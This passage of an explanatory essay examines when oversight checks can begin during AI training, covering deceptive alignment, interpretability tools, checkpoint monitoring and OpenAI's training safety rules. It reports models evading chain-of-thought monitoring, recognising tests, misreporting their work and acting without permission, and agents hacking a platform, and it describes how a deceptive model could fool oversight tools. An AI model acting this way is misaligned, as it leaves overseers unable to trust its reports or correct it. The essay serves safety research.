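For example, if a model saw a thousand times more text in pretraining than in post-training, a small disturbance should damage its fit to the post-training data about a thousand times more than its fit to the pretraining data. The experiments support the general direction of this prediction. Scores initially fell faster in larger models. In one small model, they also initially fell faster in checkpoints trained on more text, over a range of 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

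The evidence for a return to pretraining behaviour is less clear than the name suggests. The undesirable examples themselves teach undesirable behaviour, so a model could get worse without returning to its earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues point out that scores fell quickly and then levelled off, as they would expect if the model had come close to its pretraining behaviour. But a model that had learned most of what the new examples could teach might show the same curve.

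*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this 2024 work. It argues that fine-tuning examples whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would predict set off the return much more than others do. If so, developers may be able to preserve a correction by choosing later training data carefully.

Under elasticity, all of pretraining would have a lasting influence, but its beginning would not be special. The theory treats the data as a single collection and assumes, without testing, that the order in which the model saw it does not matter. The first 4 billion tokens of a 600-billion-token run would therefore account for less than 1% of that influence. In a critical period, by contrast, the same data has a much larger effect at one time than at another. Ji and colleagues say they have not validated elasticity across the whole of pretraining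 and alignment.

### The cost of correcting late

It may be better to correct a model before pretraining has gone on too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of instruction tuning to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but after tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

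To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models and added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more a given amount of noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, so a weight change of a given size destroys more of what a model knows after longer pretraining. At some point this loss can outweigh the benefit of further pretraining.

Developers can limit the damage by making smaller changes, but the model may then learn less from the correction. Springer and colleagues did not see the drop in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may happen later in larger models or not at all.

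These results measure ability, so we should be careful about extending them to dispositions. A model whose weights are more sensitive to change might lose an unwanted tendency more easily, along with some of its abilities. The results therefore show that removing an early disposition may do more damage to the model's abilities, but not that the disposition becomes harder to remove.

### Why the gap remains untested

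In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the earliest delayed start comes at 20% of 600 billion tokens, which is 120 billion. In Pythia-1B, another small model, features for whole grammatical groups are already readable by 4 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the way through Sam and colleagues' run:

4 billion ÷ 600 billion ≈ 0.7%

The models with 0% and 20% starts therefore received different data during this early period and for another 116 billion tokens. Any lasting difference between them could come entirely from those later tokens. No model in the study received different data only during the first few billion tokens, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training before such features were readable.

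The gap may be longer for safety-relevant concepts than for grammar. The studies that have found a readable concept of harm examined models only from the end of pretraining onward. If that concept typically becomes readable after 100 billion tokens, most of the period in which the 0% and 20% starts differ would fall inside the gap for harm. Sam and colleagues probed only finished models, so their results do not show when the concept becomes readable.

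Tice and colleagues' comparison starts even later. One of their models saw synthetic documents only in midtraining and another only in the final stage, both after training on 500 billion tokens without them. Comparing these two models gives evidence about the end of pretraining. A third model saw the documents throughout, but it also saw far more of them, so comparing it with either of the others mixes the effect of starting early with the effect of quantity.

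In both studies, the special data also continued until the end of pretraining once introduced. This makes sense for a developer looking for a useful recipe, but it does not test whether what a model learns early lasts without repetition. The older blurred-photograph experiment did test that, because the blur stopped and every network then saw sharp images.

These studies also measure dispositions, not goals. They count harmful completions, toxic sentences or choices between two listed actions. A model could pick the aligned action because its training documents describe AI systems doing so, even if it doesn't choose actions for the outcomes it predicts. Tice and colleagues call their questions simple measures of tendencies and say their models lack the abilities that more realistic tests require, such as using tools or reasoning over long tasks.

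They do raise the possibility that a model may be less likely to acquire a wrong goal early in post-training, and then protect it, if it starts with dispositions close to the ones its developers want. This possibility matters most for the [arguments about early goals](#could-a-goal-be-shaped-before-anyone-can-check-it). Their experiments did not test it, and they write that goal formation in language models "remains understudied". Brown and Young's work on persistent early goals addresses the question more directly, but not in language models.

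## When can a chain of checks usefully begin?

The most defensible place to begin a chain of checks is the first checkpoint where a validated tool works. The developer still has to limit what earlier training could have done, either by controlling the early data or by measuring how much that data can change the finished model. OpenAI's published rules start much later, at reinforcement learning, and they rely on containing the model as well as checking it.

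### What a useful start requires

The interpretability tool must be valid at the checkpoint where the chain begins, and it must do more than most interpretability research requires. Hubinger distinguishes between understanding one part of a network and answering a question about all of it, such as whether it contains a long-term goal. A chain requires an answer about the whole network, because a harmful goal could be in a part nobody has examined.

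If the overseer's verdict is part of the loss, the tool must also stay accurate while training optimizes the model to pass its checks. Hubinger imagines a tool that detects that a model cares about gold coins. The developer penalizes that finding and continues training. Eventually the tool detects no interest in coins, but the model may still care about them and represent them in a form the tool can't read. An overseer who reads checkpoints without training on the results avoids most of this problem. Some remains if the developer discards every run that fails and keeps the first that passes, since the tool may have misread that run.

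Checks must also come more often than the fastest relevant change:

longest safe interval = shortest time in which training could cross the buffer zone − time needed to finish a check and stop training

If training could cross the buffer zone in three hours, and checking and stopping together take one hour, the checks can be at most two hours apart. The crossing time is hard to know in advance. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older commentary on OpenAI's rules for severe risks, uses the history of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, to estimate how fast a change could be. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so the commentary says a model's risks could conceivably change over a threefold increase or less.

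For a model of fixed size, the computing power used in training grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Tripling it could mean going from 12 billion tokens to 36 billion early in training, or from 200 billion to 600 billion later. An overseer who checks every billion tokens would make 24 checks during the earlier tripling and 400 during the later one, so an evenly spaced schedule is most likely to be too sparse just after the chain begins. Models can change even faster in post-training. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights, its internal drift levelled off within ten steps.

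A useful start also needs a bound on what the gap could have contributed. A developer could get one by training pairs of models that differ only in their data before the chain begins, giving both the same data afterwards, and comparing the finished models. One pair is not enough, because two runs on identical data also differ by chance. Suppose the rate of misaligned choices varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an invented figure. Then, roughly:

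95% margin on the average difference ≈ 2 × √2 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of pairs)

One pair gives a margin of 5.7 points and eight pairs give a margin of 2 points. If eight pairs showed no average difference, the developer could conclude that this change in the early data probably moves the rate by no more than about 2 points. Eight pairs require sixteen full training runs, which is affordable only for small models. The developer would then have to argue that the bound also holds for a large model. The bound covers only the kinds of early data that the pairs compared and the behaviour that the final tests measured.

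### Five places to begin

| Where the chain begins | What the developer assumes | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random weights, with a property that holds trivially | Nothing harmful can develop before a tool works | Very little | The early checks pass whatever happens |
| At the first checkpoint where a validated tool works | Earlier training left nothing harmful that the tool misses | Validating the tool again as the network changes | An early bias makes later steps riskier |
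| At the start of post-training | An overseer can certify the base model without earlier checks | A thorough examination of a capable model | Every run built on that model inherits a fault the overseer missed |
| In retrospect, from saved checkpoints | Tools built on later checkpoints also work on earlier ones | Storage, and a verdict that comes late | The tools stop working before they reach the gap |
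| With controlled data in place of early checks | People can tell what the data will teach | Reviewing billions of tokens | Text that looks harmless has an unexpected effect |

When deception is the main worry, a random network almost certainly meets the safe initialization condition, but it passes every check trivially until the relevant concept becomes readable. Until then, the developer relies on the argument that a network this ignorant can't be dangerous. That argument is probably right, but the checks provide no evidence for it.

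Waiting for a working tool avoids these empty checks. The overseer can also tell when it is too early to begin by trying to validate the tool on a copy of the model trained to have the property. For example, a little extra training can't give a long-term goal to a network that predicts only from pairs of words, so the overseer has no positive example to test the tool on.

Ge and colleagues found that the directions that represent concepts rotate during training, so one validation won't last for the whole run. An overseer could repeat the full validation at wide intervals and, between validations, measure how far the concept's direction has turned. A large turn would be a reason to validate again immediately.

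The start also depends on which concept the overseer checks. Deceptive alignment requires both a long-term goal and an understanding of training, so showing that either is absent rules it out. Suppose a tool that checks whether the model understands it is in training works from 12 billion tokens, and a tool that checks for long-term goals works only from 90 billion. The overseer could use the first tool until the second is ready. But if the model learns at 40 billion tokens that it is in training, the first check can no longer rule out deceptive alignment, which leaves a new gap of 50 billion tokens before the second tool works. This gap is especially likely in models trained on a lot of text about AI.

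If the tool is right at 12 billion tokens and every later step preserves the property, the finished model is acceptable regardless of what happened before. So early training can do harm only by leaving something in the model that the tool misses, or by making a later step less likely to preserve the property. The first risk depends on how good the tool is, and paired runs help to estimate the second.

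### Starting from a finished base model

By the start of post-training, the model has most of the concepts that an overseer wants to check. Behavioural tests are also more informative, since the model understands the questions. Some tools, such as reading a model's chain of thought, become available only at about this point. Reasoning models write out this series of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading it could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The paper also reports that researchers worry that changes in training could make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

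However, the overseer has to certify a capable model without relying on any earlier check. Hubinger points out that doing this with tools that examine the model's internals can be circular. If a tool works only on models that aren't trying to evade it, the overseer must already know that a model isn't deceptive before using the tool to certify it. A tool that also works on deceptive models would solve the problem, but he expects it to be much harder to build than one that withstands training pressure. Training makes small local changes that people might learn to follow, while a deceptive model can plan how to evade the tool.

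Such a model might not need to know much about the tool. Hubinger suggests that it could commit itself to behaving well until something very strange happens, and rarely think about deception in the meantime. He compares this to a person learning to think in ways that fool a lie detector. Researchers can see much more of a network than of a brain, but a model may have more control over its thoughts than a person does.

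Wheaton argues that predicting text gives a model no reason to develop long-term goals. If so, the overseer has grounds to think the base model isn't deceptive before using any tool, which can partly break the circle. The argument is weaker for developers who add reinforcement learning or documents about AI before what they call post-training, so they would have to start the chain before those additions.

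Later models are also better at recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the system card (the developer's published account of a model's tests) for two OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. These results are from finished models, so they don't show how a base model would behave. But they suggest that by the time a model understands the tests, it may also be better at recognising them and evading monitoring.

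A fault in the base model can also spread to several finished models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This is sensible if the faults came from the cancelled model's own reinforcement learning, but if pretraining contributed to them, the new runs will start with the same problem.

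### Reading saved checkpoints later

A developer who has no working tool during the gap can still save the checkpoints. Once the run has progressed far enough, researchers can build a tool on a later checkpoint and work backwards through the earlier ones, validating the tool again at each and stopping where it no longer does better than its baselines. This could move the start of the chain earlier than was possible during training. The results come too late to prevent anything, but they can still help the developer decide whether to use the model or where to restart the run.

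Storage is not a serious obstacle. A checkpoint of a hypothetical model with a trillion two-byte weights would take 2 terabytes, so 600 would take 1.2 petabytes. To restart training exactly, the developer would also have to save the training algorithm's internal state, which can make the total several times larger.

The larger problem is that a concept may take a different form earlier in training. In Pythia, a tool that reads a fixed direction would probably fail at the turning point near 2 billion tokens, though a crosscoder could follow a feature through that point. Retrospective reading can therefore shorten the part of the gap where concepts are present but unreadable, but not the part where they are absent.

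Unlike the finished model, saved checkpoints can't adapt to tools that people invent later. Hubinger suspected that the only way to understand a deceptive model might be to understand how training produced it. With a good enough record of training, an overseer could see the model planning to evade the tools before it could do so. One commenter replied that this shows how such a method might work but doesn't show that every other method must fail.

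Retrospective reading also requires a tool that researchers can trust on the later checkpoint where they built it. If that checkpoint is already deceptive, they may misjudge which internal states matter. They can reduce this risk by building the tool on several checkpoints and on models with known faults, then checking whether the results agree.

### Controlling the data instead

During the gap, an overseer can read the training data, even though the network does not yet contain the relevant concepts. A developer could limit the first few billion tokens to text that seems unlikely to encourage harmful goals, then add other text once the tools for reading the network work. In a run of 600 billion tokens with a gap of 12 billion, this would affect only 2% of the data.

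People still couldn't read all of it. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 12 billion tokens is 9 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. Reading one passage in a thousand is feasible, at 600 hours, but would miss most rare material. A developer would therefore have to use automated filters or another model for most of the review, and would need some reason to trust them.

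It is also hard to know what a model will learn from a text. OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of conversations into reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* (2026) that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks on topics such as deception, flattery and health advice. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and cheating to obtain reward.

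A small amount of chosen data had broad benefits, which is encouraging. But the result also means an overseer can't predict a dataset's effects from its subject. If health conversations can make a model more honest, other apparently unrelated text might make it less honest. The experiment used post-training on a model that already had the relevant concepts, so it doesn't show that the same data would work in the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

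Filtering out everything that looks harmful may also make the finished model less safe. Li and colleagues found that some offensive text in pretraining made toxicity easier to correct later. The developer would therefore still have to test the chosen data in paired runs. Controlling the data also does not remove the influence of the network's structure, starting weights and training algorithm, which can favour some goals over others.

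### How the risk adds up

An example shows how much difference an earlier start makes. All the figures in it are invented. A run uses 600 billion tokens, the overseer checks it every billion tokens, and the relevant concept is readable from 12 billion. Each step from one check to the next has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the guarantee without anyone noticing. Then:

chance that the guarantee holds = chance that the base case is sound × (1 − 0.001)^(number of steps)

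Starting at 12 billion tokens leaves 588 steps. Even with a perfect base case, the chance of at least one unnoticed break is 1 − 0.999⁵⁸⁸, or about 44%. Starting at random weights adds twelve steps, for a total of 600, and raises that chance only to about 45%.

An earlier start could help more by removing doubt about the base case. Suppose the overseer gives the checkpoint at 12 billion tokens a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that the guarantee holds to the end is then 0.9 × 0.555, or about 50%. The chance would rise to about 55% if the overseer could start at random weights, were sure of the base case, and had working checks from there. A trivial pass doesn't achieve this, because the checks don't work in the first twelve steps and the 10% doubt would move from the base case into those steps.

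The gap could also raise the risk at later steps. If an early bias doubled the chance of an unnoticed break to 0.2% per step, the risk over 588 steps would rise from 44% to 69%. This increase is much larger than the one from adding twelve steps, so a bound on the influence of early data is worth having even when the chain starts after the gap.

To bring the accumulated risk down to 1%, the developer would need a chance of about 0.0017% per step, or 1 in 58,500. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, an overseer would need about 175,000 independent tests without a failure, by a common statistical rule of thumb. The tests would also have to resemble the faults that training produces.

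Checking less often would not solve this. An overseer who checked only each time the number of tokens doubled would have six steps after 12 billion tokens, and the same formula would give a risk of only 0.6%. But each step would cover between 12 billion and 216 billion tokens, so there is no reason to expect the chance per step to stay at 0.1%.

The steps may not be independent either. If every failure came from one shared blind spot, they would all happen together and the total risk would stay at 0.1%. If the failures never coincided, the total risk would be 588 × 0.1%, or 58.8%. So a developer has to know both how often each check fails and whether the checks share weaknesses.

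### What OpenAI requires before training continues

OpenAI has moved its safety requirements earlier in a model's development. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

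OpenAI went further after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This resembles the use of paired runs in one respect, since small experiments give developers evidence they can't get from the large run before it begins.

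OpenAI's monitoring includes classifiers that check the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text.

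These checks are very frequent, but responding to what they find takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical security breach seems likely, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. Up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause, which counts towards the stopping time in the interval formula. The monitoring also targets harmful actions, so it doesn't test whether each checkpoint has the precursors of deception.

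In September OpenAI proposed a more formal argument for continuing a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It applies the idea of a safety case to training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, and accepts that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

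According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Under them, developers should review datasets with AI agents and by hand, penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Developers also let checkpoints try to break out of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model runs, to find and close its gaps.

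People must also approve the argument. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) that someone who did not help draft it must write a dissent looking for its weaknesses, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. The developer must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery could invalidate the argument. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

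A fault can spread beyond the run where it began if developers use the model to produce data or grade other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace these uses and undo their effects. This would also help a chain of checks, because a sound base case for one model gives little assurance if an unsafe model wrote its training data.

OpenAI's approach depends less on the base case than Hubinger's does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage of use. If the starting model is unsafe, these measures may still prevent harm, but they don't stop the model from acquiring or keeping a bad goal. The company therefore also needs evidence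 about the model itself before giving it more access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of this evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or systems look for faults.

thezvi welcomed the safety-case guidelines but doubted that following them all would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. That would matter for a chain of checks, since an abandoned attempt may be the only visible sign that an earlier check missed something.

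Outside researchers have begun to get access to some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Of the four, Apollo Research will use selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions. Goodfire will study models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo's work could include the kind of retrospective reading described above, but it will cover the oversight gap only if the selected checkpoints are early enough.
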